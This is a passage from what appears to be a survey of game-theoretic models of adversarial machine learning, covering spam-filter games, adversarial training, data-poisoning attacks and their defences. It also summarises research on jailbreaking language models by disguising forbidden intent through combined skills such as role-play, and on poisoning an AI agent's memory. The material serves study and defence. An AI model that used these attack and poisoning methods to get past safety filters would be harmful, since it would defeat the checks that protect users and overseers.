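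In both games the defender chooses a vector of weights w, and the attacker chooses how mail will change. Both players minimise a cost:

Defender: Σ cᵢ ℓ_D(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_D/2) ‖w‖²

Attacker: Σ kᵢ ℓ_A(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_A/2n) Σ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

xᵢ is one of n old messages, and ẋᵢ is its altered version, which stands in for future mail. The attacker doesn't tamper with the stored messages, which the defender uses to predict what the attacker will send. The players' losses are ℓ_D and ℓ_A, and cᵢ and kᵢ measure how much each message matters to each player. ρ_D penalises large weights, and ρ_A penalises altering mail. The two losses need not be opposites, since a fraudster's profit doesn't exactly equal an e-mail provider's cost.

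In the Stackelberg version, the attacker sees the filter's weights w before choosing. Problems with one optimisation nested in another are usually very hard, but here the attacker's best response has a simple form if the loss is smooth and convex and the attacker can produce any combination of features. The attacker moves each message in the direction opposite to w, ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw with τᵢ negative, and moves it further when changes are penalised less. The defender can substitute this response into the first formula and solve a single problem. If the attacker's loss rises in proportion to the spam score and every message matters equally, the solution is an existing classifier, the support vector machine with uneven margins, which requires a wider margin on the spam side of the boundary than on the legitimate side.

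The Nash version suits an attacker who can't inspect the filter before acting. Unlike in the Stackelberg version, the two players can prepare for different equilibria if there are several. The outcome can then be arbitrarily bad for both, so the defender wants a guarantee that there is only one equilibrium.

At least one equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth, both penalty terms are strongly convex, and the players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets. Brückner and colleagues add three conditions that guarantee the equilibrium is unique. The two losses must have the same curvature, the product ρ_D · ρ_A must be large enough, and either the players must weight each message equally or the penalty for altering one message must not depend on how the attacker alters the others. In the logistic version with equal weights, the product must be at least 1. If the penalty for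 altering mail is small, say ρ_A = 0.1, the defender needs ρ_D of at least 10, which makes the filter much more cautious.

Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of an earlier theorem of this kind, from 2009. The corrected conditions are sufficient but seem stricter than necessary. In experiments, the computation still reached the same equilibrium from different starting points when the product was four times too small. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or ended at different equilibria.

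Brückner and colleagues also measured how much performance a filter loses when it is designed for an attack that never comes, which Dalvi and colleagues had not done. They trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from each of four collections. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of its blocked messages that are spam. A perfect score is 1.

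| Collection | No attack, ordinary filter | No attack, Nash filter | Attack, ordinary filter | Attack, Nash filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters here use logistic regression. The Nash filter does slightly worse without an attack and slightly better with one. How likely an attack must be to justify this trade-off varies a lot between data sets. On the provider's mail, the filter loses 0.033 without an attack and gains 0.013 under one, so by a rough calculation it is worth using only if an attack is more than about 70 per cent likely. On the mailing lists, the break-even point is about 14 per cent. Barreno and colleagues expected this kind of trade-off in general, since making a learning algorithm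 more robust against the worst case usually makes it less effective on average.

The attacks in the table come from a simulated attacker who plays the equilibrium exactly. For a more realistic test, Brückner and colleagues trained on the oldest mail and tested on later mail, divided into 80 chronological slices. The Nash filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 slices and significantly worse in 5, though I would be careful with this result. It also beat, by 57 slices to 5, a filter designed for a worst-case attacker who deletes words, which supports their view that treating the attacker as purely destructive is too pessimistic.

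Mail changes over several years for reasons unrelated to spammers, and a more cautious filter may cope better with change of any kind. The advantage was slight on TREC 2007, which covers only a few months. Brückner and colleagues also found that they could hardly estimate ρ_A from past mail, so the defender has to guess its value.

The order of play mattered very little. In their 2011 experiments on the same four collections, Brückner and Scheffer found that the logistic Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 slices and lost in 14.

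### Adversarial training and random classifiers

If the attacker wants exactly what hurts the defender, the two cost functions collapse into one, which the defender minimises and the attacker maximises. Adversarial training applies this idea to neural networks, most often to image classifiers:

min over f of Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ))

δᵢ is the change to image xᵢ, and ε limits its size, usually so that a person wouldn't notice it. Training alternates between the two players. The inner step looks for the change to each image that most increases the loss of the current classifier, and the outer step adjusts the classifier to do better on the changed images. The defender makes all these changes, so the attacker still has no access to the training data. For a neural network nobody can usually compute the inner maximum exactly. Training relies on an approximate attack, and a stronger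 attack may still succeed afterwards.

Writing the minimum on the outside means the attacker moves second. If the defender moved second instead, the loss would be the same or lower. The difference between the two losses is the duality gap. A nonzero gap means no equilibrium exists, because each player would want to change strategy after seeing the other's.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that their version of this game has no Nash equilibrium when both players are deterministic. Suppose one classifier gets an image wrong after a small shift to the left, and another gets it wrong after a small shift to the right. The attacker shifts left against the first classifier, the defender switches to the second, the attacker shifts right, and so on. If the defender instead picks one of the two at random for each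 image, the attacker must choose a shift without knowing which classifier will be used, and half the attacks fail. Randomizing helps only if no single shift fools both classifiers.

Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee a mixed equilibrium here, since there are infinitely many classifiers and possible changes to the input. Pinot and colleagues showed that some randomised classifier outperforms any given deterministic one, but left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) answers most of that question by showing that the duality gap is always zero when both players can randomise. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist, in which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by switching strategies. The defender also loses essentially nothing by announcing in advance the probabilities it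 will use to choose a classifier.

The practical benefit is less certain. Pinot and colleagues reported that, under a strong attack adapted to the defence, their randomised classifier was 55 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 42 per cent for adversarial training. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this kind of attack can badly underestimate the weakness of classifiers chosen at random from an ensemble. They designed an attack for such ensembles and found them more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models. The theorems concern the best possible mixture, and training may not find anything close to it.

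### Does a real attacker keep to small changes?

The modeller imposes the limit ε on the attacker as a rule. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defences had studied toy games unconnected to a specific security problem. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and has no particular reason to prefer a change that people can't see. A spammer needs a message that sells the product, whether or not it closely resembles an earlier one.

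They proposed that researchers state what the attacker wants, what the attacker may start from and which changes would defeat the attacker's purpose. Sometimes the change must be invisible, sometimes it must only preserve the content, and sometimes the attacker can submit anything at all. The older spam games meet this standard rather well, because they include at least an attempt to describe what a spammer gives up by disguising a message.

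### Games about prompts

With language models, the attacker typically writes the whole input, so there is often no original input to stay close to. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who hides a forbidden intent with a combination of k "skills", such as metaphor or role-play. The language model answers, and a filter uses both the prompt and the answer to decide whether to refuse. The attacker wins if the filter lets the answer through.

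The defender has a total budget c to spread over all pairs of intents and disguises, and the effort spent on a pair determines how often the filter catches it. The attacker knows these rates and picks the weakest disguise for each intent. If effort spent on one disguise gives no protection against any other, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

J = 1 − (c/M) · p_max

where M is the number of possible disguises and p_max the probability of the most common intent. The defender does best to spend the whole budget on that intent, evenly across disguises.

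M grows quickly as prompts combine more skills. With 20 equally likely intents, 20 skills and a budget of 10, the attacker succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time when each prompt uses one skill (M = 20) and 99.96 per cent of the time when each uses three (M = 1,140). Wu and colleagues conclude that a larger budget can't offset the effect of longer combinations.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that protection never carries over between disguises. Wu and colleagues' general formula allows for transfer. If effort against one disguise protected equally well against all the others, M would drop out of the formula, and the attacker's success rate in the example would fall to 50 per cent. The simple version also treats every answer that gets through as equally useful to the attacker, although they note that piling up disguises can make the answers worse.

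Wu and colleagues propose misleading the attacker about where the filter is weak. The defender sometimes accepts a forbidden request but returns something harmless and uninformative, so that a well-guarded disguise looks like a gap. The attacker then concentrates on the false gap, where the defender can also concentrate its budget. In the example, one unit of budget per intent is then enough, so a budget of 10 covers half of the intents and the attacker succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With a budget of 20, the attacker never succeeds. Wu and colleagues prove that the misled attacker never does better than the informed one.

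This has the same weakness as the anticipating spam filter of 2004, because the attacker doesn't respond to the defence actually in use. An attacker who checks whether the answers are useful, or who has read about the trick, may not stay at the false gap for long. The theorem gives the value of a successful deception, but doesn't show that the deception would work against an attacker who expects it.

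*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models the attacker's and defender's budgets rather than individual prompts. It cites an earlier model by Han and Zhu in which the two take turns during a conversation. In the newer model, the defender first decides how much to invest in finding failures before attackers do and in repairing them after a compromise. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice is to fund both activities, one or neither. Faster repair can be worth funding even when it doesn't make a compromise less likely, because it shortens the compromise and so reduces the attacker's expected gain.

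They also ask under what conditions finding and repairing failures would eventually be enough. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each unrepaired attack has at least a probability ε of being discovered in every round (this ε is not the limit on image changes), and repairs work and last. Then the chance that any attack remains unrepaired after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and a 5 per cent chance of discovery, 231 rounds are enough for 99 per cent confidence. If longer conversations keep adding new attacks, the defender can still repair each one eventually, but may never have all of them repaired at the same time.

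The assumption that repairs last is strong, since Majumdar and Chavan themselves point out that further training can undo earlier safety training. Repair can also change the game, because a defender who trains on the prompts that exposed failures gives the attackers who wrote them some influence over the training data.

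## Why does access to the training data change the structure of the game?

A spammer who can add to a filter's training data can change how it treats other people's mail. If the spammer can only send messages to a filter that has already been trained, a filter that delivers customers' orders will keep delivering them however many advertisements arrive. Barreno and colleagues argued that influence over training determines the structure of the game and the sequence of moves, while the other two axes only shape the costs.

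### The argument in steps

1. The defender's cost depends on the hypothesis f and the evaluation data E. The last step of both protocols counts nothing else.
2. The hypothesis depends on the procedure H and the training set X, because f = H(X).
3. An attacker without training access can change E but not X.
4. An attacker with training access can change X too, and therefore f.
5. An attacker with training access is free not to use it.

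Huang and colleagues describe the fourth step as "indirect influence on f", since the attacker supplies only the data.

The fifth step allows a comparison. Let V_E(H) be the highest cost an attacker can inflict on a defender who uses H when the attacker controls only the evaluation data, and V_C(H) the highest cost when the attacker can shape the training data as well. Then for every H

V_C(H) ≥ V_E(H)

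because the attacker can always plant nothing and send the same messages as before. In a zero-sum game the defender can't escape this by choosing a different H. If V_C is at least as high as V_E for each procedure, its lowest value is at least as high too.

The comparison assumes that the attacker can plant nothing in the training data and that access is free. The 2011 protocol lets the attacker plant nothing, but under the 2010 protocol they would have to reproduce a clean distribution that they may not know. If an attacker has to bribe an employee for access, the bribe reduces what they gain from it.

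### A threshold that the attacker can move

Suppose a filter gives each message a score and blocks everything above a threshold. Its training set has 90 harmless messages, with scores symmetric about 0, and 90 harmful ones, with scores spread evenly from 8 to 12. The procedure H finds the centre of each class and puts the threshold midway between them. The attacker wants to send the highest-scoring message that the filter will accept, perhaps because a blunter sales pitch sells more.

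The centres are 0 and 10 whether H uses the mean or the median, so the threshold is 5. Without training access, the attacker can do no better than a message scoring 5.

Now the attacker gets ten messages into the training set, each scoring 100. The company's staff label them harmful, which is correct, so the attacker needs no control over the labels. With means, the centre of the harmful class becomes

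(90 × 10 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 19

and the threshold rises to 9.5. With medians, the ten new messages only shift the middle of the ranking by five places, to about 10.2, and the threshold rises to about 5.1.

| Highest accepted score | Clean training data | Ten planted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from means | 5 | 9.5 |
| Threshold from medians | 5 | 5.1 |

The filter that uses means now also accepts 34 of the 90 harmful messages it trained on, so the attack helps even spammers who have never heard of it.

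Barreno and colleagues recommend comparing procedures by their breakdown point, the level of contamination at which an attacker can manipulate the result arbitrarily. A single planted message can move the mean arbitrarily far. One with a score of 829 would also raise the threshold to 9.5, and a higher score would raise it further. The attacker would have to plant 90 messages, as many as there are genuine harmful ones, to move the median arbitrarily far.

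### What changes for the two players

The example gives the defender a new reason to care about H. On clean data the two versions of the filter are identical, though in practice the mean is often the better choice, because with bell-shaped data a median needs about 57 per cent more examples to locate the centre as precisely. This gives a company a mild reason to use means if it faces only exploratory attacks, but poisoning is a strong reason to use medians instead.

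The attacker must plant poisoned data before f exists, so they have to predict the filter from what they know of H and of everyone else's data. If the company had collected 900 harmful messages instead of 90, the same ten planted messages would have moved the threshold only to about 5.5. An attacker who expected a threshold of 9.5 and sent a message scoring 9.4 would have failed. Evaluation data comes later, so an attacker who can inspect or query the finished filter can still adjust that data.

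An attacker with both kinds of access can use them together. Barreno and colleagues describe a "red herring" attack that Newsome and others devised against Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise viruses that change their form. The attacker adds an irrelevant feature to all the malicious training samples. One of Polygraph's learning methods looks for features that the samples share, so it treats the irrelevant feature as a necessary sign of a virus. The attacker then leaves the feature out, and the virus gets through because Polygraph has learned to require that feature.

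Other poisoners don't need to supply any evaluation data. Autograph, a program that writes rules for blocking computer worms, first looks for machines that behave as if infected and then studies their traffic. In the "allergy attack" of Chung and Mok, the attacker's machine scans the network so that it looks infected, then sends traffic resembling that of a legitimate service. Autograph learns a rule that blocks such traffic, and the rule then blocks the service's ordinary users. An exploratory attacker cannot do this, because the verdict on other people's traffic depends only on f, which the attacker cannot change. This is probably one reason exploratory availability attacks on learning systems are so rare.

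Training access also weakens the usual check on a filter, which is to test it on held-out data. In the exploratory game, this gives an unbiased estimate of how the filter treats untampered mail. But if the attacker contaminated the source before the company split the data, the test set contains poison too. The distortion is small in the threshold example, where the damaged filter catches 66 per cent of the held-out messages labelled harmful but only 62 per cent of the genuine harmful messages. A company that expected to catch nearly all of them would still notice that the filter was underperforming.

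The watch advertisement and its decoys are harder to detect this way. The company has labelled the decoys as legitimate, so a filter that has learned to accept them is marked correct on the decoys in the test set. The test set also contains none of the spam that the decoys are meant to help through, because that spam has not arrived yet. To detect the problem, the company needs test data that comes from a source the attacker can't reach and includes something like the coming spam.

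The order of events gives the defender one advantage against poisoning. Poisoned data has to pass through H, which the defender can design to detect it, whereas an exploratory attack arrives after training has ended. Ten scores of 100 are conspicuous in a class whose other scores are at most 12. If H discards everything above 12, an attacker with ten messages labelled harmful can do no better than place them all at 12, which moves the threshold computed from the means only to 5.1.

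The same vulnerability appears in a separate family of security games, about guards and patrols, which may not involve a classifier. Some algorithms learn which patrol strategy to commit to from the attacker's responses, assuming that the attacker responds truthfully. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) calls this assumption overoptimistic. An attacker might raid a minor target for a while so that the defender learns to guard the wrong place.

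### How surveys divide the field

Surveys of these games usually mention the influence axis but don't always organise the field by it. Dasgupta and Collins call influence the "most relevant and widely researched dimension" of the taxonomy, because it describes the attacker's behaviour and so helps the learner choose a response. However, their two main sections cover zero-sum and non-zero-sum games. They label influence in a table of twenty works, marking nineteen as exploratory.

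The labels aren't reliable either. The only work marked causative is the 2004 spam game, which doesn't belong in that category, and a work on "machine teaching" is labeled exploratory although Dasgupta and Collins describe it in their text as an attack on the training set. The axis was of little use for arranging the survey because it put nearly every work on one side, whatever its theoretical importance.

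Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019), in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, classify the games by order of play. They separate simultaneous from sequential games, split the sequential ones by whether the learner or the adversary leads, and add a class with one learner and many adversaries. They also distinguish poisoning from evasion at test time, and regard poisoning as harder because it often requires privileges to manipulate training data and labels. This fits a carefully guarded data set, but it fits a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail much less well, because anyone with the address can add to the training data.

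More recent papers differ in how much weight they give to the timing of an attack. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, come closest to the Berkeley view. They write that the structure of a game depends on factors such as whether the attack happens at training time or in use, and then on who moves first. For attacks in use, they have the learner move first because the attacker can observe an established classifier. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers attacks against groups of programs that learn to act together, gives equal weight to the time of the attack and the attacker's knowledge. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes recent surveys as sorting attacks by knowledge, objectives, capabilities and learning stage, so influence, which corresponds to learning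 stage, is one of four criteria.

### Could another choice matter more?

The attacker's knowledge is a strong alternative explanation for why access to the training data changes the game. In game theory, a player's strategy can only use information the player has, so a better-informed attacker has more strategies. The attacker can ignore that information, just as they can decline to poison the data, so the free disposal argument applies here too.

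Access to the training data lets an attacker raise the filter's threshold, while knowledge of the filter only helps the attacker get close to it. An attacker who doesn't know that the threshold is 5 may send a message scoring 3 and settle for too little, or send one scoring 7 and fail. An attacker who knows it can reliably reach 5 but never exceed it. Attackers can also often acquire this knowledge during the game. If the threshold lies between 0 and 10, ten test messages are enough to locate it to within 0.01 by repeated halving, but no number of test messages will raise it unless the filter learns from them.

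Repeating the game can give the attacker access to the training data. In Barreno and colleagues' iterated version, the players see everything that happened in earlier rounds. If the mail filter stays fixed, repetition gives the exploratory attacker more information and more chances to use it. If the filter retrains on the mail it receives, repetition matters mainly because messages sent in one round become training data for the next, which lets the attacker influence training without breaking into anything.

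Whether the players' interests are fully opposed is harder to treat as secondary. Dasgupta and Collins point out that zero-sum games allow solution by the minimax theorem and linear programming, while other games need more complicated methods. Interests can also reverse the value of training access. Suppose a company can install a filter that learns from incoming mail, or accept mail only from a fixed list of senders. With invented numbers:

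| | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning filter | Company loses 10, spammer gains 10 | Company loses 50, spammer gains 50 |
| Fixed list of senders | Company loses 30, spammer gains 0 | Company loses 30, spammer gains 0 |

If the spammer has no access to the training data, the company installs the learning filter and the spammer gains 10. If the company knows that the spammer has access, it switches to the list and the spammer gains nothing, so this spammer would be better off without access. The inequality V_C(H) ≥ V_E(H) still holds for each row, but the company has changed rows. Access can't hurt the spammer in a zero-sum game, where the spammer gains whatever the company loses. In that game, the switch to the list would give the spammer 30, which is more than the 10 it gains without access.

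So the players' interests can determine whether an attacker should want access to the training data. They don't determine which filters the attacker can bring about, and in that narrower sense the attacker's influence over training still determines the structure of the game.

Attackers can face budgets in both games. An exploratory attacker may be limited in how many queries it can make or how far it can change a message before the message loses its purpose. In an example from Benfield and colleagues, a lightly reworded phishing message keeps a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of meaningless letters scores 0.735. The meaningless string evades their classifier better, so an unrestricted attacker in the model would choose it, although it would be useless to a real one. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules it out. This limit greatly changes the attacker's best move,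 but the attacker still acts only on the evaluation data.

In the causative game, the kind of change the attacker can make to the training data can matter as much as the amount. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) considers an attacker who adds a small amount of data to a clean training set. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) considers one who makes an imperceptible change to every training example. The median handles the first kind of attack well but has no advantage against the second. In the threshold example, an attacker who can raise every harmful score by 1 moves both centres from 10 to 11 and both thresholds to 5.5. A defender who knows only that the game is causative therefore can't choose between procedures.

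### Does a small enough budget erase the difference?

The strongest case against treating influence as a difference in kind starts from these budgets. Suppose the attacker in the threshold example can plant k messages, none scoring above 100. With means, the threshold becomes

(900 + 100k) / (2 × (90 + k))

which is 5 for no planted messages, about 5.5 for one, 7.4 for five and 9.5 for ten. Nothing dramatic happens between zero and one. If the single planted message can score no more than 11, the threshold moves only to 5.005. A causative game with a tiny budget is then an exploratory game for every practical purpose, and the difference between controlling 1 per cent and 40 per cent of the data is far more important than the difference between 0 and 1. On this view the contamination rate is the real variable, and "exploratory" is just a name for one end of its scale.

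The smooth transition depends on H and on the cap on scores. Without the cap, an attacker who plants one message can push a threshold computed from means as high as they like, so their best result jumps from 5 to unlimited as soon as k exceeds zero. With medians, this jump does not occur, even without the cap. How much harm an attacker can do with a small budget therefore depends partly on which procedure the defender chooses, and the defender has to make that choice as soon as the attacker has any access to the training data.

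A small share of the training data can also have a large effect on how the filter treats the one message the attacker cares about. The watch decoys may not change how the filter treats nearly all other mail, so the contamination rate and the overall error rate could both be close to zero while the attack succeeds completely.

The objection is still right about the size of the damage. If H is robust and the attacker's share of the data is tiny, the two games can have nearly the same value, and the defender may reasonably spend the money elsewhere. The inequality compares the games only for the same H, so it doesn't rank attackers who face different filters. For example, an attacker who poisons the filter that uses medians gets a score of 5.1 accepted, while an attacker with no training access gets a score of 7 accepted if the company has carelessly set its threshold at 7.

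## Who moves first in a poisoning game, and does it have an equilibrium?

Suppose a company decides in January how it will train its spam filter, a spammer plants messages in February, and the company runs the training in March. The company moves first if its move is choosing the learning procedure H, but second if its move is producing the filter f. The poisoning literature uses both descriptions.

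Barreno and colleagues treat H as the defender's move, so the defender leads and the attacker responds. Many later papers take H as given and treat the numerical weights of f as the defender's move. The attacker then leads by planting data, and the learner follows by training on it. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu consider both orders realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning. A company unaware of poisoning trains on whatever mail arrives, while one that is aware of it can choose H with the spammer in mind.

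The defender can't move first by fixing f, though. If the weights were final before the planted data arrived, the data couldn't affect them, and the attacker would be playing the exploratory game instead.

Brückner and Scheffer object to models in which the side that generates the data moves first. Their objection concerns the data a filter meets in use, where that side would have to disclose its changes before the learner commits to a model. The learner would then only have to fit a model to the changed data, which is hardly an adversarial problem. The objection is weaker for poisoning, because the attacker attacks by giving the learner data to train on. The disclosure is also incomplete, since the learner doesn't know which of the messages it receives were planted.

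### A training run inside an optimisation problem

With the attacker in the lead, the game looks like this:

choose D_p to maximise L(D_v, w*)

where w* minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

D_p is the planted data, D_tr the clean training set, w the weights and L the loss. D_v is a clean validation set on which the attacker measures the damage. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. To judge each candidate set of poison, the attacker has to solve the inner problem, which is the training run, to find the model the learner would get.

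Trying candidates one at a time is hopeless when there are a thousand planted images with hundreds of pixels each. The attacker needs a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every pixel. The planted data don't appear in L(D_v, w*) directly and only affect it through the trained weights, so the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

∂L/∂D_p = ∂L/∂w* · ∂w*/∂D_p

The first factor is how much the validation loss changes when the weights change, which ordinary training software can compute. The second is how much the trained weights would move if the attacker changed the planted data slightly and the learner retrained.

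The implicit function theorem gives the second factor without any retraining. When training has finished, the slope of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero. Call that slope g. If the attacker changes the planted data a little, the weights have to move just far enough to bring g back to zero:

∂w*/∂D_p = −(∂g/∂w)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂D_p

The threshold filter that uses means is small enough to check by hand. Its harmful class has 90 genuine scores xᵢ, and the attacker plants one more, p. The mean w minimises the sum of squared distances to all 91 scores, and the derivative of that sum with respect to w is g = 2Σ(w − xᵢ) + 2(w − p). Since ∂g/∂w is 182 and ∂g/∂p is −2, w moves by 2/182 for each unit of p. The threshold lies halfway between the two class means, so it moves by 1/182. Raising p from 10 to 829 therefore raises the threshold by 819/182 = 4.5, from 5 to 9.5, which agrees with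 the direct calculation.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

According to Lu and colleagues, Liu and Chawla had already applied a Stackelberg game to a linear classifier in 2009. In their game, the adversary moves first and perturbs the whole training set. They searched for the adversary's best move with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. In 2010 they simplified the game to a constant-sum game, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, and extended it to support vector machines and logistic regression.

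Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, replaced the search with the gradient method. Because bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, Mei and Zhu considered only learners with a convex loss and data that the attacker can change by small amounts. For these learners, the inner minimisation is equivalent to the equations that hold at its minimum. The attacker changes the data a little along the gradient, retrains, computes a new gradient and repeats.

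Their attacker minimises the sum of two terms: the distance between the learned model and the model the attacker wants, and the effort of changing the data. The threat model of goal, knowledge and capability didn't require a term for effort. In one experiment, the attacker wants a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. The filter is a logistic regression trained on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages. Deleting the word from every message works, with an effort of 390. The optimised attack instead lowers the word's frequency in spam and raises it in legitimate mail, which takes an effort of only 232.

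In another experiment, the best attack depends heavily on how the modeller measures effort. The number of days a year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen fell by about 0.1 days a year from 1900 to 2000, and the attacker wants to hide this decline. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack alters all 101 values, but if it is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last value, by a lot. Mei and Zhu suggest using such calculations to decide which data a human analyst should check. The analyst would need to know which measure of effort matters to the attacker, because the advice to look at extreme values only fits the second.

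Neural networks don't have a convex loss, and for them ∂g/∂w is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Lu and colleagues avoid building this matrix by using conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method that only requires the matrix's products with particular vectors. They also train a second neural network to turn training images into poisoned ones, which lets them produce the whole batch at once. The poisoned images keep their original labels, and in attacks on neural networks they look very much like clean ones.

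The poison budget was 3 per cent of the clean training set's size. After adding the poisoned images, Lu and colleagues trained each model from scratch on the combined data. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 is a deeper network than the others.

| Data and model | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, poisoned (%) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35 | 89.56 | 2.79 |
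| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04 | 96.54 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13 | 98.02 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44 | 65.15 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95 | 89.41 | 5.54 |

The new attack roughly doubled the error rate of ResNet-18, from 5 to nearly 11 per cent, though the losses in accuracy look modest. The best earlier attack on logistic regression did just as much damage, lowering accuracy by 2.79 points, but earlier attacks on the neural networks did much less. The best of them against the three-layer network lowered its accuracy by 0.37 points and took 239 hours to compute, compared with 15 hours for the new attack. Planting images with wrong labels lowered that network's accuracy by 0.05 points.

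The game is not zero-sum, because the learner minimises its loss on the training set, poison included, while the attacker maximises the loss on clean data. A company training a model also wants low loss on clean data, so its real interests may well be directly opposed to the attacker's, but it minimises the wrong loss because it doesn't know about the poison. Some earlier attacks simplified the problem by having the attacker maximise the same training loss that the learner minimises. This rewards the attacker for adding images that are hard to fit, whether or not they make the model less accurate on other images. When Lu and colleagues tried this version, it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 0.02 points and made the two neural networks slightly more accurate.

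They also computed the attack with the defender moving first, and the losses on MNIST fell from 2.79, 1.50 and 1.11 points to 2.56, 1.06 and 0.47. The attacker therefore did better by moving first, unlike the spammer in the game of word filters and link filters, who did better by moving second. The company in that game could choose its reply, but a learner that always trains on whatever it receives is completely predictable, so an attacker who leads can plan for its reply. This planning clearly matters, since an attack computed against a model that never retrains caused losses of only 0.05 points for logistic regression and 0.02 for the three-layer network.

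The reversed experiment also only partly reverses the order of moves, because the poison has no effect until a model trains on it, so the learner still moves last. The results compare two ways of computing an attack, and are weaker evidence of what a defender would gain by choosing H first.

### A filter that never settles

In *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ou and Samavi (2019) let the defender choose the radius of a filter. Before training, the defender finds the centre of the data and discards everything beyond that radius. The attacker chooses how far from the centre to put the poison. Poison further out does more damage if it survives the filter, but a smaller radius discards more genuine data. The players choose at the same time, and the game is zero-sum, with the defender's loss equal to the damage from surviving poison plus the harm from discarding genuine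 data.

Suppose the filter's radius is 10. The attacker's best response is to put all the poison at 10, the edge of what the filter keeps. The defender's best response is a radius slightly below 10, which removes all the poison and hardly any genuine data. The attacker then moves the poison in to the new edge, and the defender tightens the filter again. Eventually the poison is so close to the centre that losing the genuine data outside it would do more harm than leaving the poison in. The defender then does best to drop the filter, since a filter that catches no poison only removes genuine data. The attacker responds by moving the poison as far out as possible, and the cycle repeats.

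So no pair of fixed choices is stable unless the distance at which poison starts to benefit the attacker is exactly the distance at which further tightening stops benefiting the defender. According to the abstract, the paper proves that no pure equilibrium exists, but because of this exception the proposition states only that one is "very unlikely to exist".

A mixed equilibrium does exist. The defender draws the radius at random, with probabilities that make the attacker indifferent between the edges of the possible filters. For each edge, the damage that a poisoned point would do there, multiplied by its chance of surviving, must be the same. Ou and Samavi computed approximate solutions for Spambase, with a support vector machine and an attacker who controls 20 per cent of the training data:

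| | Share of data removed | Probability | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 5.8% or 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
| Three filters | 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.4% | 86.1% |

In the two-filter mixture, poison at the edge of the tighter filter always survives, while poison at the edge of the looser one survives 51.2 per cent of the time. The attacker is indifferent between the two positions only if poison at the outer one does about 1.95 times as much damage when it survives. Both mixtures gave higher accuracy than any fixed filter against an attacker who knew its radius, and using more than three filters made little further difference.

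The exact probabilities are less reliable. By the same rule, the three-filter mixture implies that poison at the 9.4 per cent edge does half as much damage as poison at the 5.8 per cent edge. The two-filter mixture implies 51.2 per cent as much damage at the 15.7 per cent edge, but poison there should do less damage than at the 9.4 per cent edge because it is closer to the centre. The two mixtures can't both be exact solutions for the same damage curve, which Ou and Samavi say they estimated from the experiments with fixed filters.

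The attacker and defender chase each other only if they move simultaneously. If the defender announces a fixed radius and can't change it, the attacker puts the poison at its edge and the game ends. The defender can work out the total loss for each radius in advance and choose the radius with the smallest loss, although the mixture would do better.

*MEMSAD* (2026) studies attackers who plant entries in the memory that an AI agent searches. The defender first commits to a detection threshold, then the attacker responds. An equilibrium exists if the threshold must lie in a fixed range that includes its endpoints. This is unsurprising because, in the proof, the defender cares only about the attack's success rate. A stricter threshold never lets more poison through, so the strictest permitted threshold is always a best choice. Whether an equilibrium exists is harder to establish if the defender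 also wants to avoid deleting genuine entries.

### Whether to attack at all

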